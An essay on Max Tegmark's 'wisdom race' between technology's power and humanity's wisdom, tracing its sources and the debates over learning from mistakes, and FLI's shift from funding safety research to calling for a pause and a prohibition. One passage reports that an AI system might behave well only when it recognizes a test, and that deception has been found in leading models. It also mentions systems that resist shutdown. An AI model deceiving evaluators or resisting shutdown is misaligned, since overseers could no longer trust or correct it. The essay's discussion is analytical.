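# Max Tegmark's "wisdom race" between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it

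## What the wisdom race is and where the idea came from

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks humanity is in a wisdom race. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, he describes it as a race between technology's growing power and "the growing wisdom with which we manage it". He thinks a good future depends on wisdom winning. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. According to *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the future of AI, he founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

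### What counts as power and what counts as wisdom

In Tegmark's framing, power is whatever technology enables people or machines to do, for good or ill. He opens the essay with five headlines from 2015 about an AI system that mastered 49 Atari games without instructions, a self-driving car that saved a life in Seattle, a Pentagon request for $12 billion for AI weapons, a Chinese team that edited the genes of human embryos, and a Russian cobalt bomb. He treats all five as signs of the same race. In December 2017, he told a Boston audience that science is "completely morally neutral" and amplifies what humans can do, according to a transcript from the Michael Dukakis Institute.

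Tegmark gives examples of wisdom but no strict definition. They include devices such as fire extinguishers, seat belts and airbags; institutions such as driving schools, laws and economic systems; and technical research on keeping AI systems beneficial. In August 2017, Wilson and Tegmark spoke to students on a panel at MIT, at the end of a school on how intelligence works (*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). Tegmark told the students that their courses had dealt almost entirely with power and that this session was about "the wisdom part". He then wrote a list of topics, including jobs, courts, autonomous weapons, software that crashes or gets hacked, and who should be in control if machines become smarter than people.

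The most sensible way to read "wisdom" here is as anything that may help keep a technology beneficial. An airbag, a weapons treaty and a moral decision about who should govern have little else in common. On this reading, some things belong to both sides of the race. For example, a computer that nobody can hack is both a wiser design and a more powerful machine.

### The argument of the 2015 essay

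Tegmark wrote the essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and other thinkers one question a year. The question that year was which recent scientific news was the most interesting and why it mattered. Edge dates his answer 27 December 2015, and FLI republished it on 7 January 2016.

Tegmark attributes the rapid growth of technology's power to breakthroughs that make further breakthroughs possible. Once technology is twice as powerful, people can often use it to build technology that is twice as powerful again. He compares this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. If every doubling takes the same time, power grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings and about a millionfold in twice that time. This does not yet show that wisdom must fall behind, because better tools also help people design safeguards, for example by letting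 them simulate car crashes on faster computers.

The essay's case for a growing gap therefore rests on the fact that people have so far acquired wisdom by learning from mistakes. They invented fire alarms after fire and seat belts after cars. Tegmark writes that it was acceptable for wisdom to lag for a while because it would catch up when needed. (In the Boston talk he said instead that people had "always stayed ahead" by learning from mistakes. The essay's version is more accurate, since people invented safety measures such as fire extinguishers only after encountering the danger.) With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, he thinks wisdom must come in advance and so "needs to progress faster", because the first serious mistake might also be the last.

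After 13.8 billion years, the universe has produced beings who understand some of it and can reshape it. In the essay, Tegmark sees two possible outcomes for them. Either they win the race and life flourishes for billions of years, or they lose and go extinct. He expects this to be decided "probably within centuries or even decades". There are surely other possible outcomes, and Tegmark describes one in his later book *Life 3.0*, a global surveillance state so powerful that nobody could ever topple it. Humanity would then have lost the race without going extinct.

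### Why wisdom lags: the Nash equilibrium

If nearly everyone would rather flourish than die out, it is odd that the race is close. Tegmark calls the decision to win it a "no-brainer" and then asks why humanity did so little about climate change for so long, and why it has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. He credits Tallinn with the answer that people's incentives have driven them into a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone, even if everyone would be better off changing together.

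Overfishing, one of the essay's examples, shows how this works. Suppose two fleet owners share a fishing ground (the numbers are only for illustration). If both hold back, each earns 3 a year. If both overfish, the stock shrinks and each earns 1. If only one overfishes, that owner earns 4 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other does, each owner earns more by overfishing, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both overfish and earn 1, although they could have earned 3. An owner who understands this and holds back alone earns 0 instead of 1.

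Everyone in the fishery example, including the owners, understands the danger, yet the damage continues. This differs from the point about learning from mistakes, where an accident teaches people about a danger they had not understood. When Tegmark says that wisdom lags, he is therefore describing a lack of knowledge in one half of the essay and a failure to act on knowledge in the other. Research can supply the missing knowledge, but addressing the failure to act requires changing what each party stands to gain, for example through a quota backed by a fine.

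Tegmark's remedy has a social part and a technical part. He wants the social sciences to help build a society in which individual incentives match the welfare of humanity as a whole. In his account, evolution gave humans compassion, and when more complex technology made compassion insufficient, people developed peer pressure, laws and economic systems. He argues that more powerful technology will require even stronger incentives for those who develop, control and use it. As examples of the technical work he wants, he points to biologists studying whether and how best to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and to AI researchers who had begun, with philanthropic money, to study how to keep future systems beneficial. He calls wisdom "the laggard" in the race but thinks it gained momentum in 2015.

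Climate change fits the Nash equilibrium well, because each country pays for its own cuts in emissions while the whole world shares the benefit. Accidental nuclear war fits less well, because a false alarm is an error that no one has an incentive to make, although the rivalry that keeps missiles ready to launch does resemble the fishery. Tegmark asserts in one sentence, without arguing for it, that many of humanity's most stubborn problems, from infighting to deforestation, have this "same root cause".

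At this stage, Tegmark wanted to win the race by investing in wisdom rather than by slowing the development of AI, which he considered "both unrealistic and undesirable". In his 2017 Boston talk, he compared the two approaches to winning the Boston Marathon by running faster or by serving the competition two-week-old shrimp the night before.

### How old the phrase is

Tegmark's worry predates the phrase "wisdom race". In *Life 3.0* he traces it to the age of fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, and says that he slipped a chapter on the subject into his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, which he was promoting in January 2014. He published these recollections in 2017, and their wording may also date from then, since his earlier writing sounds different. In *Life As We Know It*, an answer for Edge from before he founded FLI, he complained that humanity spends less than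 a millionth of its resources on safeguarding its planet. He added that even a 1% chance of runaway growth in machine intelligence within our lifetime would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on the issue. His theme there is complacency, and he mentions neither a race nor wisdom. When he announced the launch of FLI in May 2014, he still wrote of reaping the benefits of technology and avoiding its risks.

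Tegmark had paired power with wisdom by January 2015. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, his answer to that year's Edge question about machines that think, he wrote that the power of our technology "must be matched by our wisdom in using it" (Tegmark, 2015). He already used the fire extinguisher as an example, but he did not yet describe a race or claim that learning from mistakes had stopped working. He called it natural to get a new technology working first and to consider its effects on society once success is in sight.

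Stephen Hawking described the race publicly four months later, in a speech at the Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes him calling the future a race between technology's growing power and "the wisdom with which we use it." Tegmark's December sentence is nearly the same, except that wisdom is also "growing" and people "manage" technology rather than "use" it.

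It is not known whether Hawking or Tegmark first wrote the sentence. Hawking's first known mention of the race is earlier than Tegmark's, but Tegmark was earlier to mention the match between power and wisdom. Hawking advised FLI, and in 2014 the two men wrote *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, an op-ed on the risks of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The sentence could easily have passed between Hawking and Tegmark in conversation or in a draft.

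Tegmark has repeated the idea ever since. In the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, he described it as a difference in speed, writing that he had long feared that the power of technology "was growing faster than the wisdom with which we manage it". In interviews around the book, he called it a race again. He used the sentence at the MIT panel five days before publication, and on publication day in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Life 3.0* (2017). He also used it in an essay for the American broadcaster NPR, quoted by MIT News, where he tied winning to "ditching our outdated strategy of learning from mistakes". In April 2018 he brought the wisdom race to a much larger audience with a TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. The phrase is older than the book, contrary to some web summaries, since the Edge essay appeared twenty months before *Life 3.0*.

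### Russell, Asimov and Amodei

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had used the image of a race more than sixty years earlier, in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952). In a passage that Akiyoshi Matsushita reproduces, Russell described a "race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". If people's aims are foolish enough, he argued, every gain in skill makes matters worse, because it helps them achieve those aims more fully. He thought humanity had survived so far because of its ignorance and incompetence, and that more knowledge would bring more sorrow unless wisdom grew as much as knowledge.

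Tegmark thinks people survived because they learned from accidents and their safeguards caught up, while Russell thinks they survived because they were too weak to do themselves fatal harm. Both can be true, since the seat belt is a case of learning from accidents, and no medieval king, however foolish, could have wiped out the species. But if Russell's explanation accounts for much of our survival, then our long record of surviving is little evidence of how good people are at catching up. This would strengthen Tegmark's conclusion, though he does not make this argument in the essay.

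The larger difference concerns what people are trying to achieve. Russell, in *Knowledge and Wisdom*, says wisdom includes a sense of proportion, an awareness of the ends of human life, and a gradual escape from the "tyranny of the here and now". He imagines a Mr A and a Mr B whose mutual hatred is destroying them both. His cure is to persuade each that the other has only the normal share of human wickedness, so that they stop wanting each other's ruin. In Tegmark's 2015 essay, people have sensible goals and their incentives trap them. This improves on Russell in one respect, because it explains how disaster can happen even when no one's goals are foolish. But it leaves out people who want something terrible, and those who cannot agree on what a good future would be.

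Tegmark did come back to the question of goals in his TED talk, which the subtitling site Amara transcribes. Borrowing another image from Tallinn, he compares AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. He brings in the wisdom race under steering. He discusses the destination separately, as "the elephant in the room that almost nobody talks about", and reports an opinion poll in which most people wanted superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than humans in all ways) but disagreed about who or what should be in charge. At the MIT panel he had counted the same question as part of wisdom. His usage is inconsistent, and the short version of the idea that people quote doesn't mention a destination.

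The other source of the idea is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The epilogue of *Life 3.0* opens with his 1988 remark that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", which he called the saddest aspect of life. Tegmark adds that society can no longer wait for its wisdom to catch up, because some mistakes may leave nobody able to learn from them.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies at the front of AI development, presents a similar idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The essay starts with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological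 systems have the maturity to wield it. This maturity is close to what Tegmark calls wisdom, but Amodei's advice is more cautious than Tegmark's. He considers passing through this adolescence inevitable, warns that regulation often backfires, and recommends limited rules for now, "while we learn whether or not there is evidence to support stronger ones". He thinks that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be one or two years away, which would leave little time for that learning.

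## Why Tegmark says we cannot learn from mistakes, and whether he is right

In the 2015 essay, Tegmark spent only a few sentences on why people can no longer rely on learning from mistakes. He gave a fuller argument in *Life 3.0*, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017). It has five steps:

1. People have kept technology beneficial by learning from mistakes, as they did with fire and cars.
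2. This has worked because accidents have usually been so few and so limited that the benefits outweighed the harm.
3. A more powerful technology can cause worse accidents.
4. Power keeps growing, so at some point a single accident could do more harm than all the benefits put together.
5. As technology grows more powerful, people should therefore rely less on trial and error and more on proactive safety, which means work to prevent an accident before it has happened even once.

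Tegmark thinks society already follows this advice to some extent, since it invests more in nuclear reactor safety than in mousetrap safety. A bad mousetrap bruises a thumb, and the manufacturer can improve the next model.

Few people would reject the conclusion that we should rely less on learning from mistakes, but Tegmark's audiences have often heard something stronger. In the TED talk he called learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and for AI that matches humans at every task. The physicist Brian Keating, in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (2018), took the book's message to be that humanity has room for "neither procrastination nor mistakes this time".

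The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defended the stronger claim in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Nobody can learn from such an outcome and try again, so he calls the reactive approach "unworkable" and asks for foresight and a willingness to bear the moral and economic burdens of prevention. He contrasts these risks with Chernobyl, Bhopal, AIDS and the two world wars, disasters from which humanity as a whole recovered.

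Bostrom also remarks that nuclear reactors have no chance of destroying the planet, which makes them an awkward example for Tegmark. They show that people spend more on prevention when accidents are worse, but reactor accidents leave plenty of survivors to learn from them. Accidental nuclear war, which Tegmark mentions in the same passage, fits his argument much better.

### What else the argument needs

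Suppose, for illustration, that a technology brings 1,000 units of benefit. Five accidents that each do 1 unit of harm leave 995 units, and people learn something from each of them. One accident that does 2,000 units of harm, the kind Tegmark warns about, leaves a net loss of 1,000. But if that accident has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is 200 units, and the technology still brings a net benefit of 800 units on average. The expected harm exceeds the benefit only if the chance of the accident is above 50%.

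The size of the worst accident alone therefore cannot determine how much we should give up to prevent it. Safety work that removed the 10% chance entirely would be worth up to 200 units. Giving up 50 units for it would be well worthwhile, but giving up 300, perhaps because the work delayed the technology for years, would do more harm than good.

Tegmark's argument is also much stronger for accidents that kill everyone than for accidents that are merely very expensive, and his wording in *Life 3.0* covers both. Survivors of an expensive accident can redesign the technology to make another less likely. Extinction leaves nobody to do this, and the loss includes whatever later generations would have enjoyed. If ten technologies each carried an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9¹⁰).

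### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that the need for proactive work is generally growing relative to the need for reactive work. In his reading of history, technology has mostly improved gradually and leading teams have had only modest leads, so it has usually made sense to wait for a concrete problem and then prevent variations on it. He considers nuclear power a particularly bad example for Tegmark because excessive proactive regulation has "arguably killed it".

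Hanson adds that even a real trend would not support Tegmark's conclusion about AI, only somewhat more caution with each new technology. Tegmark treats future AI as an extreme outlier that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong, and this needs a separate argument. Hanson looks for one in the book and finds a story about a sudden leap. In the book's opening chapter, a small team starts an AI system that redesigns its own software, and within three days the system can read and write like a human and make world-class animated films. Hanson thinks the support for such a leap is thin. It includes Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found, and a historical trend toward coordination on ever larger scales. The closest precedent Hanson can think of is when our ancestors acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy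 one another, and after that humans still needed roughly a million years to take over.

Hanson is right that the five steps do not establish anything special about AI. But the argument that we cannot learn from mistakes does not depend on a sudden leap, because gradual progress can also lead to a mistake that nobody survives. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals over decades, and Bostrom thinks this created a substantial chance of a war that might have ended civilization. Gradual progress in AI would still give more warnings, because small failures would probably come before large ones and people could learn from the small ones.

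### Wildavsky on why safety needs trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer, and that people who try to prevent every accident misunderstand where safety comes from. He thinks resilience, by which he means learning from error how to bounce back in better shape, is usually a better strategy than prevention. But he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so he and Tegmark disagree less than one would expect from their slogans.

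*When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, explains how this is supposed to work. A free society lets very many people try new things on a small scale. Some of these attempts end badly, but they reveal the danger before society commits to a response. An engineer designing car safety features in 1850 would have had no crashes to study and might well have protected passengers against the wrong things.

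Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, in an article for the economics website Econlib, say that preventing a harm requires knowing in advance what it will be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. They think this is often impossible. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organizational capacity, which help with problems nobody foresaw. The Wildavskys also warn that safety rules can cause deaths by making people poorer, and quote Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

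The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not change Wildavsky's mind. Four days later, on 1 April 1979, he wrote to the editor of *American Scientist* about his earlier article, which argued that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". In the letter (Wildavsky, 1979, in *Trial Without Error*), he denies that the breakdown refuted him, on the grounds that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life.

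The obvious reply is Bostrom's point that only survivors can bounce back. Longer lives and safer factories are evidence about dangers that most people survived. Katzman (1988), in a friendly review of *Searching for Safety*, notices a related gap. He suggests preventing accidents when a technology is familiar and its consequences are not catastrophic, and building a general capacity to respond when a technology is unfamiliar. Superintelligence, as Tegmark describes it, is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, so people may know too little to prevent an accident, and there may be nobody left to respond to it. Wildavsky therefore gives a good reason to fear that advance safety work will fail, but this does not make waiting safer.

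One way to keep learning from mistakes is to run trials too small to be fatal. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research and threats to the atmosphere. They agree that learning from mistakes is hard with such technologies, even when extinction is not at stake, because the damage may be irreversible and may take a long time to appear. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate. But regulators had been more sensible than Morone and Woodhouse expected. The regulators limited the damage an accident could do, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested for dangers deliberately instead of waiting to discover them through experience. Such testing is proactive safety in Tegmark's sense, and it supplies some of the knowledge that Wildavsky thought only trials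 could provide.

### Resilience, and whether there will be time for it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI. In their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), resilience includes work done before any harm occurs, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defenses for critical infrastructure. Tegmark could support all of this. Many people who worry about superintelligence also favor nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such limits are hard to enforce and leave society depending on a single point of failure.

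They also reject calculations like the worked example above. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past events and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, lowering the chance from 10% to 0.1% reduces the value of complete prevention from 200 units to 2.

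This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say how much prevention is enough, but it does not show that the chance is small. Bostrom points out that people must act on their best current estimate even when the true risk may be zero. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but it would have been reckless to ignore the possibility before anyone knew that. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to such uncertainty with more research and with policies that help whichever view of AI is correct. They admit that some policies do not meet this standard. Releasing AI models openly, for example, may strengthen defenders but make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously go ahead with such policies for now and prepare to change course.

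They expect AI to give people a chance to learn because organizations hand over responsibility gradually. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reassurance fails for systems smarter than people. In *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that a method that worked on earlier systems may fail on a smarter one, and that "everyone is already dead" before anyone can try again.

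The disagreement is about whether good behavior in small tests predicts good behavior when the stakes are high. A system that behaved well only because it recognized the test would pass every stage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They acknowledge that researchers have already found some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help detect it too. Relying on this would be unwise without evidence that detection is keeping up.

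Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), allows that precaution is sometimes warranted but calls for a stronger justification, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists. Their main precedent is cybersecurity. When computer worms began to spread through networks and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Society did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers briefly had the advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience against AI. The precedent is good evidence about damage that people can repair, but much weaker evidence about Bostrom's risks, because even a brief advantage for attackers could be enough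 for a fatal attack.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse raise a different worry, which does not depend on a fatal accident. They imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, so that the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because human thought and political institutions would be hard to speed up to match, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

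If technology advanced ten times as fast and evidence of harm still took 25 years to arrive, as it did with DDT, people would by then have adopted as much new technology as they would in 250 years at the old pace. Some evidence would surely arrive sooner, since AI could also speed up research on hazards, but faster research would not shorten the decades that some poisons take to cause cancer.

This argument also avoids much of Hanson's criticism, because it does not depend on one team finding a secret breakthrough. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if current trends last until AI does about as much research as people, AI's research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organizations adopt new technology slowly, though they agree that regulators could be too late if adoption were fast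 enough. The claim that people may not learn quickly enough is easier to defend than Tegmark's claim that they cannot rely on learning from mistakes at all, and it supports much of the same preparation.

### Apollo, nuclear power and recombinant DNA

Three historical cases can show whether and how people have ever made a dangerous technology safe in advance, but not how often this succeeds, because people pick such cases for being famous or for suiting an argument. Choosing cases better would not remove a second bias. Humanity has survived every accident so far, so the record contains no accidents of the kind that worries Tegmark most.

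Tegmark's own model is the Apollo program. In the TED talk he says that NASA systematically thought through everything that could go wrong when it put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them where nobody could help them. He credits this safety engineering with the success of Apollo 11. But in January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen, and the hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out in time. In the two and a half years between the fire and the Apollo 11 Moon landing, NASA gave the capsule a hatch that opened outward quickly, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad.

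Apollo therefore relied on both foresight and learning from a fatal mistake, which weakens it as a model for technologies that allow no mistakes. It also gives some support to Tegmark's fear, since a well-funded program with excellent engineers overlooked a danger that killed its first crew before launch.

Nuclear power is the case on which the two sides differ most. Morone and Woodhouse report that by 1988 American reactors had run for more than two decades without significant harm to public health. The accident at Three Mile Island revealed bad management, maintenance errors, operator errors and design errors. Yet the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1% of what they receive from natural and other background sources in a year. Prevention had failed at several points, but the harm to health was still small. (Their survey covers only the United States, so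 it leaves out the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986.)

Hanson blames regulation for what happened to the industry afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a powerful public backlash in many countries, which arose because people felt the safety impacts locally. If needless rules made reactors too expensive, society overspent on prevention, but if accidents and the fear of them turned the public against reactors, better prevention might have saved the industry. None of them gives cost figures, so their remarks cannot settle which explanation matters more. Nuclear power does show that concerns about safety can deprive people of much of a technology's benefit, whether through regulation or lost trust.

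The best precedent for Tegmark's view is research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in 1972. The natural next step was to put the new DNA back into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. By 1973 better methods had made such experiments much easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of them, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended that the research continue under safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, made the guidelines a condition of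 its funding.

The precautions came before any known accident. Regulators then relaxed the guidelines as new information arrived, and by 2015 few constraints remained. Morone and Woodhouse had already reported thousands of experiments without a known health problem. Scientists had learned mostly from experiments that went well.

It is much harder to say whether the precautions prevented anything. Biologists later found that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, which suggests that the new combinations were less alien than people had feared. The moratorium also delayed promising research. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter calling for the moratorium, but soon changed his mind and voted against the organizers' document at Asilomar. But the guidelines improved laboratory safety in general, which would have been useful even if recombinant DNA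 had posed no danger.

Asilomar also bears on the Nash equilibrium that Tegmark blames for the lag in wisdom, because no laboratory ignored the moratorium, though any could have gained an advantage by doing so. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter, and notes that leading molecular biologists organized the effort themselves. In 2015 she saw less of this in AI, where researchers rarely led the work on their field's risks. The biologists also had the advantage that they could study a suspect bacterium behind physical barriers, and it could not work out what they wanted to see.

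## How the idea has been used, from funding research to calling for a halt

The idea of a wisdom race can support two policies, and FLI has pursued both. Until 2017 it tried to speed up the growth of wisdom, mainly by funding research. Since 2023 it has also tried to slow the growth of technology's power, first by calling for a six-month pause and then by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Either policy could help wisdom catch up, so the idea of a race doesn't establish which is better.

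### Speeding up wisdom

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter recommending more research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, including Stuart Russell and all three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The letter was easy to sign because it praised the potential benefits of AI, mentioned "potential pitfalls" without describing any, and did not call for a slowdown in AI development.

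The signatures persuaded Elon Musk to give FLI $10 million. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, including $1.2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. Three teams worked on AI systems that learn what people want by observing their behavior. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system could detect that it was failing to handle a new situation. Other teams worked on explaining AI decisions to people, on human control of weapons and on the economic effects of AI.

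Tegmark connected these grants to the wisdom race in an interview published by Carrier Management (2015). He described the race in his usual words and said that all investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent. "This is the first time there's been an investment in the other," he said. This was an exaggeration, since one grant went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the problem for years. But the field was very small, and Open Philanthropy also considered the grant round an important step in its development.

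In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA in 1975. The conference produced the *Asilomar AI Principles*, a list of 23 non-binding principles. Under one, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, which was also the policy of the 2015 grants. Under another, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles allow superintelligence if people develop it for the benefit of all humanity, and they allow self-improving AI under strict controls.

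Tegmark was still against slowing down in 2017, when he told the American radio network PRI, "I don't think we should try to stop technology. I think it's impossible." He wanted to win the race through planning and safety research.

### The pause letter and what changed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it, as did Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures.

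Much of the letter was still about speeding up wisdom. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a set of answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that six months was not enough to finish this work. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This is awkward, because a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up. FLI hoped that a short pause would build the political will for the rest.

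Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark that September for the news site Semafor, in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, and asked what he had been trying to accomplish. Tegmark answered that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that a machine with GPT-4's command of language and common knowledge was decades away. He added that technology was moving much faster than policymaking, so he wanted safety standards that would slow the riskiest developments and give governance "a chance to catch up". He had given a similar reason on a podcast that spring, saying that safety research was not keeping pace with AI development and that a coordinated pause was the only chance to make the necessary changes.

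New estimates of how fast the technology is advancing could change the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that making superintelligence safe takes ten years of work at the current pace. If superintelligence is thirty years away, there is no need to slow anything down. If it is three years away, even tripling the pace of safety work is not enough, since the work would still take three years and four months. Someone who wants wisdom to win the race would then have to ask for a delay.

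In the Semafor interview, Tegmark did not call this a change of mind or mention the wisdom race. The link to the wisdom race is an inference from his talk of catching up, though a safe one. A month later, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told US senators that the pause was meant to let institutions, understanding and safety tools catch up with the companies.

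The change is also smaller than it looks. FLI never proposed to stop technology, or even AI in general, and Tegmark complained to the senators that many headlines had missed this. The pause letter is therefore compatible with his 2017 remark to PRI, but not with his 2015 essay, in which he called slowing the development of AI itself unrealistic and undesirable. By 2023 he was telling Albergotti that superintelligence was "not inevitable" and that believing otherwise was defeatism.

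### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, FLI released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a broad consensus among scientists that its development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in".

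*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the early signatories, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, former Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, considers them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI has since counted more than 106,000 signatories.

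The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the sentence does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

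The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes the same prohibition among 33 principles that a coalition agreed on in New Orleans that January. It repeats some wording from the Asilomar Principles, including that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but goes much further on other points. In 2017 FLI accepted self-improving AI under strict controls, whereas the Declaration rules out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown. It also calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and for criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited systems target children or whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

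In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) names unions, churches and progressive groups among the supporters. Bannon, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also endorsed it. Hardin also mentions an FLI advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, more than the first round of research grants.

Neither the Statement nor the Declaration mentions a wisdom race. The demand for scientific consensus fits the idea well, since it amounts to requiring that people know how to control superintelligence before they build it. In Tegmark's rocket metaphor, this demand is about steering. The demand for public buy-in is instead about the destination, since people could refuse a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe, for example because they did not want machines to run the world.

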